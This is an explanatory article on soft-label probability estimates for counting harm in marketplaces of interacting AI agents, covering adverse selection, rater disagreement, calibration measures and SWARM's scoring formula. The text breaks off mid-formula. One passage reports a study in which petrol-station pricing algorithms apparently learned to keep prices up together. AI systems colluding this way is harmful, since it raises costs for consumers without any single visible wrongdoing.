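# Probabilistic soft labels for measuring harm among interacting AI agents

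## Why harm among many agents is hard to count

A soft label is a number from 0 to 1 that an observer gives to an event instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Researchers who study large populations of AI agents use soft labels to estimate how much harm interactions between the agents cause when nobody can check each interaction directly. The observer uses whatever signals each interaction left behind to estimate the probability that it was harmful, then adds up the probabilities over the whole population.

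An AI agent is a software system, now usually a large language model with tools, that pursues a goal with some independence on behalf of a person or a company. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but acknowledge that the line between an agent and an "AI system" is not always clear. When they wrote, systems of many advanced agents were still rare outside controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Companies have since begun to build services for such systems. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where agents hire and pay each other, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). PYMNTS also reported on a Mastercard service for payments between agents in *Mastercard Enables AI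 Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026).

### A marketplace of agents

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, describes how one agent could hire another in a marketplace. A planning agent with a contract to review splits up the job and searches a public registry for an agent to summarise the indemnification clauses (the clauses that settle which party covers which losses). Another agent advertises that skill, takes the task and returns a clean, well-organised summary within seconds. The planner pastes it into the final document. The summary is wrong, because the hired agent runs on a small, cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but is unreliable about who indemnifies whom. Mittal calls this failure "confident-wrong". A log of crashes and timeouts would not record it, because there was no error message and no delay.

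Each hire is an *interaction*, which is a single exchange between two agents, such as a trade or a reply to a message. The *ground truth* of an interaction is whether it was in fact harmful, as established by a trusted but more expensive check. Here, a lawyer would check the summary against the contract. If that takes an hour, a marketplace with 100,000 hires a day would need 100,000 lawyer-hours daily. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper about safety in groups of agents, that the volume of interactions may make human verification practically infeasible.

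The marketplace operator therefore relies on a *proxy*, an observable signal that stands in for the ground truth. Examples include whether the planner sent the summary back for correction, whether an automated checker rejected it, and whether the planner hired the same agent again. These signals don't measure the harm directly. A planner that cannot see the mistake will not send the summary back, and may well hire the same agent again.

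The operator can use the proxy to assign a *hard label*, a verdict of harmful or not harmful. Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for agent markets. An AI judge reads the finished work and the contract terms and returns pass or fail, and an automated contract then pays or withholds payment. A *soft label* instead records the uncertainty as a number. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) proposes soft labels for this setting and presents a simulation framework built around them, SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems). SWARM turns signals into a soft label using a rule called a *proxy label model*. The rule gives each interaction a value *p*, the probability that it was beneficial. The probability of harm is 1 − *p*, so a summary with *p* = 0.6 has a harm probability of 0.4.

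### Harm that arises between agents

Hammond and colleagues observe that developers do test their systems in isolation, and much of their report gives reasons why that is not enough. An operator who tests each agent before it enters the registry, and rejects the bad ones, would therefore still need to measure harm among the agents it admits.

Small errors compound when agents hire other agents. Mittal extends the contract example into a chain, in which the planner hires agent A, which hires B, which hires C. If each is right 85% of the time, the final answer is right only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). An examiner who passes each agent at 85% could therefore certify a service that fails about two times in five. This calculation assumes that the agents fail independently and that no later agent repairs an earlier mistake. Mittal also argues that agents with shared training data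 tend to fail on the same inputs. If all three fail on the same hard contracts, the chain is right more than 61% of the time. But shared failures also make second opinions unreliable, because an agent asked to check the work is likely to make the same mistake.

Hammond and colleagues measured a loss of this kind. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles and answered the questions after every rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This is a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers per step, which an editor might tolerate in a single rewrite. The models are old and newer ones may lose less per step, but repeated losses would still compound.

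Agents can also fail together when each correctly follows the rule it learned. In another experiment from the same report, the researchers trained one model on American driving conventions, under which a driver yields to an emergency vehicle by moving right, and another on Indian conventions, under which the driver moves left. Together, these models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Testing either model alone against its own country's rule would presumably have revealed no fault, because the problem came from pairing them. Forty scenes is a small sample, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

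Hammond and colleagues conclude from such cases, under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", that capable agents can still produce disastrous outcomes together when all of them are aligned, however similar their objectives are. By "aligned" they mean that an agent acts according to the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it represents.

Blame is also hard to place. Tomašev and colleagues describe four agents that produce a financial report together: one coordinates, one finds the company filings, one extracts the figures and one analyses the trend. If the extracting agent copies revenue from the wrong year, the analysing agent does correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and the coordinator accurately summarises that analysis. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the phrase "problem of many hands" for the difficulty of tracking accountability in such systems. They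 still include testing single agents among their four proposed layers of defence, but they hold that the properties of individual agents do not necessarily predict what the collective will do.

All this is a case for labeling each interaction, which will catch more harm than certifying each agent. Savitt's project page for SWARM likewise places emergent risk "at the interaction level, not the individual agent level". In the driving case, the label would go on the failed encounter. In the chain, interaction labels help only if somebody labels the final delivery, because each link has a harm probability of 0.15 while the finished document has one of 0.39. Interaction labels will still miss some harm. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, which the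 researchers took as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices up together. No single sale at such a station looks harmful, because a driver pays only a few cents more than under competition, and the harm shows only when somebody compares whole markets.

### Adverse selection

Tests of individual agents can also mislead because of which agents get the work. When buyers cannot see quality, the trades that go through tend to be the bad ones, a problem economists call *adverse selection*. The classic account, *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), uses the example of second-hand cars. The owner knows whether a car is sound or a "lemon" (a dud), but the buyer knows only the odds. Good and bad cars must therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for the owner of a good one.

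*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, describes a version with two qualities of car. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Every car should be sold, since buyers value it more than its owner does. But if half the cars are lemons and buyers can't tell them apart, they will pay at most the average value, $7,000, so owners of good cars keep them. Buyers then expect only lemons and offer no more than $4,000, and only lemons are sold. With these values, good cars leave the market once lemons make up more than a third of all cars. If a quarter were lemons, buyers would pay up to $8,500 and the good cars would stay.

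Akerlof showed that market outcomes can get worse when quality comes in many grades. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *P* up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *P* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *P*/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at 3*P*/4, which is less than *P*. Raising the price above 2 doesn't add any better cars to the market. No trade takes place at any price, although buyers value every car more than its owner does.

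Mittal applies the argument to agents. Today's registries list an agent's skills but not how often it succeeds at them, so a careful agent and a careless one have the same entry. Care requires spending on computing power and evaluation but earns providers nothing extra, so they have a reason to stop paying for it. Tomašev and colleagues make the same point about safety checks, which add cost and delay and so may put the safer agent at a disadvantage.

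The experimental evidence is thinner than these arguments. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested models in a simulated market of buying and selling agents and found that all of them strongly favored the first proposal they received, so that answering quickly brought 10 to 30 times the advantage of answering well. An agent that stops to check its work would do badly there. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) simulated a gig market in which agents bid for jobs and nobody observes true skill, only a public reputation. When the platform revealed the winning prices, agents undercut one another and spent less effort on training. However, the model with the largest market share, 15.0%, bid far below the posted budgets yet had one of the best average reputations, while the runner-up, with 14.2%, had one of the worst. The simulation is also easier than the contract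 example in one respect, because it scores every finished job and feeds the score into the agent's reputation, whereas the planner with the wrong summary has no true score for the finished job.

Harm among many agents is hard to count because the average agent and the average hire can differ. Suppose half the agents in a registry are careful and wrong 5% of the time, and the other half are careless and wrong 30% of the time. A test of every agent gives an average error rate of 17.5%. But if the careless agents are faster and cheaper and win four jobs in five, the error rate among actual hires is 25%. Aiersilan and Savitt base one of SWARM's measures, the quality gap, on this idea. It is the average *p* of the interactions that agents accept minus the average *p* of those they reject, and a negative gap is a sign of adverse selection.

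### What a verdict discards

Once the operator has a probability of harm for each interaction, the simplest next step is to count every interaction above a cut-off, say 0.5, as harmful, but this can hide large differences in expected harm. Suppose two marketplaces each have 1,000 hires, and every hire has a harm probability of 0.4 in the first marketplace and 0.05 in the second. No hire reaches the cut-off, so the count is zero in both. Yet if the probabilities are right, the expected number of harmful hires is 1,000 × 0.4 = 400 in the first and 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 in the second.

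If each hire has a harm probability of 0.4 and must be judged separately with only this information, "not harmful" is the best guess, and it will be right 600 times in 1,000. But all 400 mistakes are harmful hires recorded as harmless. No harmless hires are recorded as harmful to offset them, so the total is 400 too low. Aiersilan and Savitt make the same point about a single interaction. If a proxy supports 60% confidence that an exchange was beneficial, labeling it "safe" discards a 40% risk that somebody has to manage at the population level.

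The count is still wrong with a different cut-off. At 0.3, all 1,000 hires in the riskier marketplace count as harmful, 600 more than expected, and none in the safer marketplace do. An operator could pick a cut-off that happens to give the right total for one mix of hires, but the total would be wrong as soon as the mix changed.

Some decisions still require a yes-or-no verdict. A payment must be approved or blocked, and the planner must either use the summary or discard it. An operator can make these decisions by applying a cut-off to the estimated probability of harm, and still keep the probability for the count, which would lose information if only the decisions were recorded.

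The figure of 400 depends on the probabilities being right. Suppose lawyers reviewed the 1,000 hires with a harm probability of 0.4 and found 100 bad summaries. The verdicts would have been off by 100 and the soft labels by 300, and the 400 would also look like a measurement. Aiersilan and Savitt list this among their framework's limitations. They say that the formula that turns signals into probabilities is a simplification, and that real use would require calibration against human-labelled ground truth. The signals may look perfectly normal when a fluent agent is mistaken, so the case for soft labels depends on whether about 40 in 100 interactions with a computed harm probability of 0.4 really did harm, and whether that remains true as the agents change.

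## What a soft label can mean

An auditor can check a harm probability of 0.4 against outcomes only if it is the probability of an event that either happened or did not. The auditor can then check whether 40 in 100 interactions with that label did harm. Many systems produce numbers between 0 and 1 that are not probabilities of such an event.

Suppose a selling agent tells a purchasing agent that most firms of its size regret waiting and that the discount ends tonight. The purchasing agent signs a one-year software contract. Of 100 people who read the exchange, 60 call it harmful and 40 call it ordinary selling. The marketplace operator labels the message 0.6 for harm, which would be *p* = 0.4 on SWARM's scale, where *p* is the probability of benefit. How the operator can use the label depends on which of four quantities it represents.

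### Four readings of 0.6

In SWARM, the label is the probability of a hidden fact. Aiersilan and Savitt assume that every interaction has a true value *v*, either +1 (beneficial) or −1 (harmful). To read the sales message's label this way, the operator has to specify the fact, for example that the buyer's company would have been better off without the contract. An auditor might establish that a year later from usage logs. One audit can't refute a label of 0.6, because either result is compatible with it, but auditing a batch of interactions labelled 0.6 can, if the share of bad contracts is far from 60%. Averaging makes sense here because a population's mean harm probability is its expected share of harmful interactions.

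The 0.6 could instead be the share of surveyed raters who object. Perspective, a Google service, scores online comments in this way. A score of 0.9 means that 9 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic, according to guidance that Modsys reproduces. The service will run until the end of 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Asking more people from the same population would show whether the estimated share is wrong. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 raters and over 40 with five, so a three-to-two vote is a very poor estimate of the share. The share also depends on the population the raters come from. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found some form of disagreement on 85% of comments, and linked people's perceptions to factors such as their own experience of harassment.

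When a soft label is the share of raters who object to a message, the average label is the chance that a random rater objects to a random message. It is not a count of harmful messages. For example, the average is 0.6 if 60% of raters object to each of 1,000 messages, but also if all raters object to 600 of the messages and none object to the other 400. An operator would have 600 messages to remove in the second case, but none that raters agree are harmful in the first.

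A third possible meaning is the degree of harm. Content filters from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, return a "severity score" with six possible values, one of which is 0.6. AWS's *Score definitions* explains that the score describes the content, not the model's confidence. The sales message might get 0.2 on such a scale because the pressure was mild, even if everyone agreed about it. A severity score is wrong if people who apply the same definitions consistently place the message higher or lower.

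Averaging degrees of harm requires equal steps in the score to add equal harm, as they would if the score measured money lost. Going from 0.2 to 0.4 must add as much harm as going from 0.8 to 1. Suppose every message in one marketplace scores 0.4, while in another 70% score 0 and 30% score 1. The averages are 0.4 and 0.3, so the first looks worse. But if a message at 1 does ten times the damage of a message at 0.4, the second has three times as much harm per message.

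Some providers distinguish severity from probability. Google warns in its developer documentation that the probability it assigns to content being unsafe does not indicate how severe the harm is. AssemblyAI's *How do Content Moderation severity scores work?* describes a service that gives probabilities, summing to 1, for low, medium and high severity.

Finally, 0.6 may be a classifier's raw confidence. OpenAI describes its moderation scores as the model's confidence that a text belongs in a category such as harassment or violence. Its earlier documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, added that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The sales message could score close to zero on this classifier, because no category covers misleading sales pressure. Raw scores at most rank messages by how likely they are to be harmful, so they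 would be wrong if messages at 0.6 turned out harmful more often than messages at 0.8. Their average has no unit until somebody checks the scores against outcomes.

SWARM's *p* is meant as a probability of a hidden fact, but the user sets the steepness, *k*, of the formula that computes it from a raw score. A raw score of 0.2 becomes *p* = 0.60 at the default *k* = 2, 0.55 at *k* = 1 and 0.69 at *k* = 4. The evidence is the same each time, so finding the right *k* requires data on outcomes.

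The wording of the question given to raters can confuse these quantities. Potato's *Soft Label / Probability Distribution*, a help page for an annotation tool, describes sliders that let a rater spread 100 points over several labels. In one example, raters assign points "based on how much each applies", which is a degree, and in another they do so "to reflect your uncertainty", which is a probability. The tool stores both answers in the same format.

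### Why raters split

A vote share can differ from a probability even when all raters are judging the same hidden fact. If 100 raters see the same evidence and each thinks harm is 55% likely, all 100 will vote "harmful" and the share will be 1.0. A 60–40 split therefore shows that the raters differ in what they know, what they count as harm or how carefully they read. The operator could tell them how the contract turned out. If the split disappears, they had disagreed about the fact. If 40 still call the message fair selling although the buyer lost money, the raters disagree about what counts as harm, which an audit can't settle.

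Researchers who treat such splits as information rather than error call them *human label variation*. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites several analyses that attribute most disagreement to systematic causes such as ambiguity, and less to carelessness. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) is more cautious and does not classify the variation as wholly signal or wholly noise. That seems right for the sales message, because the split depends partly on who is on the panel. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that annotators differ in how readily they use each label, so a new panel could turn 60–40 into 50–50 for the same message.

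The soft label also depends on how the question is asked. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines raters who find more than one answer reasonable but must choose one. Suppose 40 of the 100 raters accept only "harmful", 20 accept only "not harmful", and 40 would accept either. If those last 40 divide evenly, the vote is 60–40 for "harmful". If they all give the seller the benefit of the doubt, it is 40–60. In both cases 80 raters consider "harmful" a reasonable answer, but we can't learn that from a yes-or-no question.

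Disagreement also clusters at the boundaries between categories. In HateXplain, a collection of posts that annotators labeled hateful, offensive or normal, 42.6% of all disagreement is between hateful and offensive, according to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026). Models trained on hard labels and models trained on soft labels both lost over 22 percentage points of accuracy on contested posts, and a model with a separate output for each annotator lost 28. Some loss is expected when a narrow vote decided the "correct" answer, but the result is evidence that soft labels don't make a model good at borderline cases.

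### Whether a model can supply the split

No operator will pay 100 people to read every sales message. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, found that an average of six careful raters per item was enough to improve the models they trained. Even six is far too many for a marketplace with 100,000 hires a day, so the obvious substitute is a model that predicts what share of people would choose each label.

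Pavlovic and colleagues tested one kind of substitute for human labels on images of handwritten digits. For their harder set, a neural network made images by blending two digits, and an existing digit-recognition model labelled them. They asked 480 people to say "yes", "no" or "unsure" to each possible digit. The human majority differed from the model's label on about 33% of these images, compared with about 3% for ordinary handwritten digits.

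Pavlovic and colleagues then trained small networks on the model-made labels. On images that divided people, these networks scored 77% to 88% against the model-made labels but only 54% to 56% against the human majority. An operator who checked a harm model only against other model-made labels would not see such a gap. Training on human soft labels added 4 to 7 points over training on the human majority vote, and roughly halved the distance between the networks' predictions and the human split on contested images. They caution that results for digits and small networks may not carry over to language.

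The results for language are similar. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues asked four language models to name the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, 40 times per comment, and compared the spread of answers with the spread among human annotators. The two spreads correlated at only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for a much smaller model trained on human-labeled comments. Inoshita and colleagues stress that people disagree because they perceive things differently, while repeated sampling only shows how a model distributes its own output.

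Asking the model directly for the proportion works better. Ni and colleagues compared the two methods on hate speech, emotion and chatbot preferences, and the direct question produced an estimate closer to the human split in 98% of comparisons on contested items. Training models to reason towards verifiable answers made them worse at predicting the split. On contested items, these models beat their conventionally trained counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning models' outputs, which usually relied on the assumption that all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way. These were 2025 models, and larger ones did somewhat better, though size helped more with predicting the majority than the split.

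*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds, more favorably, that models disagree with people, and with one another, mostly on the texts that also divide people. Both findings can be true, because a model may have difficulty with the texts that divide people without predicting what proportion of people would choose each label. The operator could therefore use disagreement among several models to choose which sales messages to send to human raters, but not to conclude that 60 in 100 of them would object.

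### Scoring a model against a probability

The usual error measure for testing such a model, the *expected calibration error*, can mislead. It sorts predictions into bins, such as 0.5 to 0.6, and takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share of cases labeled 1. It then averages these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. This calculation needs labels that are 0 or 1. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (Leznik, 2026) proposes a version for labels that are themselves probabilities, which replaces the share of 1s in each bin with the average soft label.

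Leznik demonstrates the difference with a simulation in which a formula gives the right answer. Each case has an input *x* between −3 and 3, and its soft label is 1/(1 + e^(−*kx*)), the same S-shaped curve that SWARM uses. The perfect model outputs exactly this number. For the ordinary measure, Leznik rounds the label, so every case with *x* of at least 0 counts as a 1. With *k* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, the soft label and the perfect model's prediction are both about 0.6, but the hard label is 1. All the cases near 0.6 become 1s, so their bin has a gap of about 0.4 between the predictions and the hard labels.

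The perfect model scores 0 on the soft measure at every sample size. Its ordinary error settles at 0.1151, and increasing the sample from 500 to 10,000 cases only makes that figure more precise. An overconfident model, which raises the 0.6 to 0.77, gets an ordinary error of 0.0385 because exaggerated predictions lie closer to rounded labels. In another experiment, Leznik set *k* to 0.5, which keeps all soft labels between 0.18 and 0.82, and compared five models in pairs over 1,000 runs. The ordinary measure ranked the better model first 40% of the time, while the soft measure did so 90% of the time.

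These figures measure the error caused by rounding, and they don't show that the ordinary measure fails with real outcomes. Leznik concedes that if each hard label is drawn at random from the true probability, the perfect model's ordinary error shrinks to zero as cases accumulate. The ordinary measure compares averages, so Leznik goes too far in arguing that it would penalise a correct prediction of 0.51 by about a half, whatever the outcome, and so score 0.99 as better. Among 1,000 cases with a true probability of 0.51, about 510 are positive, which leaves almost no gap for a model that predicts 0.51 and a gap of 0.48 for one that predicts 0.99.

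The right measure for the sales message therefore depends on what the 0.6 means. If it is the probability that the buyer lost out, audits supply real outcomes and the ordinary measure is appropriate. If it is a share of raters, a majority vote rounds it to 1, and a model that correctly predicts 0.6 scores worse than one that predicts 1. Ni and colleagues show with the same numbers that a model with full confidence in a 60% majority has no calibration error, even though its prediction does not reflect the 40% of raters who disagree.

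A zero on the soft measure shows only agreement with the label. A model that copied SWARM's *p* perfectly would score zero even if *p* had nothing to do with harm. Averaging within bins can also hide mistakes. If half the messages have a rater share of 0.2 and half have 1.0, a model that predicts 0.6 for all of them scores zero.

### The case for keeping the number

The argument for soft labels rests on four premises:

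1. Some interactions are uncertain or contested.
2. A hard label records them in the same way as clear cases.
3. Somebody will later need the difference.
4. The soft label is accurate enough to supply it.

Raters often disagree, which supports the first premise, and the second is true by definition. The marketplace operator who wants a total of harmful hires is one example of the third, and model training is another. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that reducing votes to one label makes models overconfident about ambiguous cases, and the digit experiments support this. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) makes a similar case for statistical analysis, finding that a model's probabilities improve regressions that also use human labels. The fourth premise is the weak one, particularly for model-made labels, and has to be tested separately for each use.

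Even if a hard label would be simpler, a soft label still lets the operator decide whether to deliver the sales message or block it. As with payments that must be approved or blocked, making that decision loses information only if the operator then discards the score. OpenAI's moderation service returns both a yes-or-no flag and the scores behind it, and OpenAI recommends the flag for a first decision and the scores for logs, audits and human review.

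Keeping the score matters because the best cut-off depends on costs, which differ between users and change over time. Let *q* be the harm probability, *L* the loss from delivering a harmful message and *C* the cost of blocking a fair one. Blocking is better when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*C*, or when *q* is above *C*/(*C* + *L*). If a bad contract costs $400 and a lost sale $100, the cut-off is 0.2 and the operator should block a message with a harm probability of 0.6. If a lost sale costs $800, the cut-off rises to 0.67 and the same message should go through. An operator who stored only the label "harmful" would have no score to compare with the new cut-off. The scores worth reviewing also depend on staffing. The guidance that Modsys reproduces suggests that a site with few moderators might review only comments scored 0.9 or higher, while a large publisher might give extra time to those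 between 0.3 and 0.7.

This formula works only if the 0.6 is the probability of a fact. If it is a share of raters, a cut-off of 0.2 means one objector in five is enough to block a message. Guerdan and colleagues call the cut-off "a policy determination", and here it determines how much weight a minority of raters gets, which cannot be worked out from the price of a contract. If the 0.6 is raw confidence, a cut-off of 0.2 has no fixed meaning.

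An operator who wants to reuse old scores has to record, along with each score, the model version or number of raters that produced it. OpenAI says that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and that policies built on the scores may need recalibration, so a 0.6 from March and a 0.6 from October may not be comparable. The number of raters matters as much for rater shares. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on one rating per item differed from decisions based on the whole population of raters for 30% of items.

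## How observable signals become a probability

A marketplace operator has to compute soft labels from the signals that hires produce. SWARM uses a formula with weights its designers fixed in advance. Another approach is to run several imperfect checks on every interaction and use their agreements and disagreements to estimate how much each check should count.

### SWARM's formula

Aiersilan and Savitt start from five observable signals. Two are numbers from −1 to 1: progress on the task and the change in the other agent's engagement. The other three are counts of rework cycles, verifier rejections, and tool-misuse flags.

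Each count becomes a signal that starts at 1 and falls towards −1 as the count rises. The rework signal is 2 × 0.3^*n* − 1 after *n* rounds of rework, which gives 1, −0.4 and −0.82 after zero, one and two rounds. Rejections and misuse flags follow the same formula with 0.4 and 0.5 in place of 0.3, and the average of those two values is the verifier signal. SWARM then adds up the four resulting signals and converts the total into a probability of benefit:

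score = 0.4 × task progress + 0.2 × rework signal + 0.2 × verifier signal + 0.2 × engagement

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*k* × score)), with *k* = 2

Suppose the planner from the contract example sends the summary back once and then accepts it. Task progress is 0.8, engagement rises by 0.3, and there are no rejections or misuse flags.

| Signal | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task progress | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
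| Rework (one round) | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.08 |
| Verifier (no rejections or flags) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Engagement | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Score | | | 0.50 |

With a score of 0.50, *p* is 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, so the harm probability is 0.27.

Aiersilan and Savitt explain that task progress has double weight because it is the only signal that measures the outcome directly. They weight the other three signals equally to avoid favoring one kind of failure over another without data, but the score still penalizes some failures more than others. The first round of rework requested by a client lowers the score by 0.28, the first rejection by 0.12 and the first flag for tool misuse by 0.10, because rejections and misuse share a single weight and the rework signal falls faster.

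Repeated failures of the same kind soon have little further effect on *p*. With no rework, the summary would have had *p* = 0.83. One round of rework lowers it to 0.73 and a second to 0.70, but further rounds cannot lower it below 0.68.

The formula also counts the absence of complaints as evidence of benefit. An interaction with no progress, no change in engagement and no complaints scores 0.4, which gives *p* = 0.69. The planner pastes the confident but wrong summary straight into the final document. If it also records the task as complete and engagement again rises by 0.3, that summary gets *p* = 0.85, well above the 0.73 for a summary that somebody read closely and sent back.

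### The limits of the scale

The score ranges from −1 to 1, so *p* has to lie between 1/(1 + e^2) = 0.12 and 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88. Even if every interaction were flawless, the toxicity rate (the average harm probability of accepted interactions) would be 0.12. That is two-fifths of 0.3, the level above which the SWARM project page says the rate is a sign of "serious problems". This minimum depends entirely on *k*, so raising *k* from 2 to 4 would lower it to 0.02 with no change in what the agents did.

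The weights also affect the level of *p*. Aiersilan and Savitt compare three sets of weights, with the weight on task progress rising from 0.25 (equal weights) to 0.4 to 0.8. The average *p* for honest agents rises from 0.681 to 0.742 to 0.865, while the average for adversarial agents falls from 0.150 to 0.098 to 0.034. They conclude that the choice of weights doesn't change the ranking of interactions, and honest agents do score far higher under all three sets. But whether a population crosses a fixed toxicity threshold, such as 0.3, depends on the level of *p*. If every interaction were accepted, a population of only honest agents would have a toxicity rate of 0.32 under equal weights, above the threshold, and 0.14 with a weight of 0.8 on task progress.

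Two of the adversarial averages are also impossible under the published formula. No single interaction can have a *p* below 0.119, so no average can be 0.098 or 0.034. Those values would need average scores of about −1.1 and −1.7, or a *k* of at least 2.2 and 3.3 respectively, but the paper gives *k* = 2 for all setups. The honest average of 0.865 also looks too high. Honest agents typically make task progress of about 0.8, which gives only 0.84 with those weights, even with perfect values for everything else. The figures may come from a different *k* or another version of the code. Until somebody reconciles them with the formula, they are weak evidence that the results are robust to the weights.

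In this formula, the odds of benefit, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal e^(2 × score), so each signal multiplies the odds by its own factor, whatever the other signals are. This also holds for the learned methods. Moving task progress from its worst value to its best multiplies the odds by 5, and the same change in any other signal multiplies them by 2.2. Aiersilan and Savitt chose these factors by judgment. With labelled outcomes, they could estimate the factors directly, but the methods below try to do so without any.

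### Inferring error rates from agreement

Medicine already had this problem, because doctors disagree about patients whose true condition nobody can establish. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the truth. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery.

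Their model has two ingredients. The first is the prevalence of each true state, π(*k*), where *k* might be "harmful" or "harmless". The second is a table of error rates for each rater, where *C*₁(*k*, *x*₁) is the chance that rater 1 gives the answer *x*₁ when the truth is *k*. If the raters make their mistakes independently once the truth is fixed, the probability of each state after three answers is

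P(truth = *k* | answers) ∝ π(*k*) × *C*₁(*k*, *x*₁) × *C*₂(*k*, *x*₂) × *C*₃(*k*, *x*₃)

where ∝ means that the results for all states must be rescaled to add up to 1. The result is a soft label. As in SWARM, every signal multiplies the odds by a factor, but here the factor depends on how reliable the rater is.

To estimate the error rates, the method starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority vote. It measures each rater's errors against that guess, uses the errors to recalculate the probabilities for each case, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change. Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximization, or EM.

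Agreement between raters can be enough to reveal how accurate each one is. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a shortcut that makes this easier to see. Suppose raters A, B and C label thousands of sales messages as harmful or harmless, and each rater is as accurate on harmful messages as on harmless ones. A and B agree on 74% of messages, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each percentage and subtracting 1 puts it on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the three agreements become 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If the raters err independently, each of these numbers is the product of the two raters' accuracies on the same scale.

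That leaves three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the two agreements that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't gives the square of A's accuracy on the new scale: 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. A's accuracy is therefore 0.8 on that scale, or 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

These accuracies can change how a message is labeled. Suppose A calls it harmful, B and C call it harmless, and half of all messages are harmful. The odds of harm are (0.9/0.1) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.7) = 0.96, so the harm probability is 0.49. A majority vote would label the message harmless, even though A's answer almost balances the other two.

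The square root can be positive or negative, and agreement rates can't show which sign is correct. Raters with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with one another exactly as often as A, B and C do. The method therefore has to assume that the raters are mostly right, and agreement can't test that assumption. If all three raters mistook blunt language for harm, they would agree very often, and the method would give them high accuracies even though they were detecting bluntness rather than harm.

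Walter and Irwig (1988) showed in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that three is also the smallest number of raters that works without further assumptions. When raters can have different error rates on positive and negative cases, two raters give five unknowns but only three independent frequencies to estimate them, while three raters give seven of each. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method with only two language models as raters, and constrained the estimates with 400 human labels and a built-in assumption that both models were usually right.

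Walter and Irwig tried the method on three radiologists who had independently read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining around the lungs. They estimated that 5.4% of the men had it and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of true cases. These estimates imply a 27% chance of a real case when only the first reader marked an X-ray and a 6% chance when only the second did, whereas a majority vote would treat both X-rays as clear. The chance is lower for the second reader because that reader raises more false alarms.

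However, the estimated miss rates were rough, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. Although there were many X-rays, very few of the men had the condition. An operator estimating how often each check misses harm would have the same difficulty wherever harm is rare.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three annotators per item, who made more mistakes on one category than the other. The Dawid–Skene method, which learns annotators' error rates, recovered 88.1% of the true labels, while majority vote recovered 79.4%. The advantage makes sense because a vote count cannot allow for a rater who is reliable on one category but not the other.

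### Rules in place of raters

The raters can be short programs instead of people or models. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) uses programs called *labeling functions*, each of which assigns one of two labels or abstains. A marketplace operator might write one that outputs "harmful" when a client sends work back twice, one that outputs "harmful" when a message contains a false deadline, and one that outputs "beneficial" when the client hires the same agent again. Rules like these take little effort to write, but they are often wrong and contradict one another.

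In the simplest version of the model, each rule *i* votes with probability β*ᵢ*, and its vote is correct with probability α*ᵢ*. Both labels are equally common. The probability of a particular truth together with a particular set of votes is then

P(votes, truth) = ½ × *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

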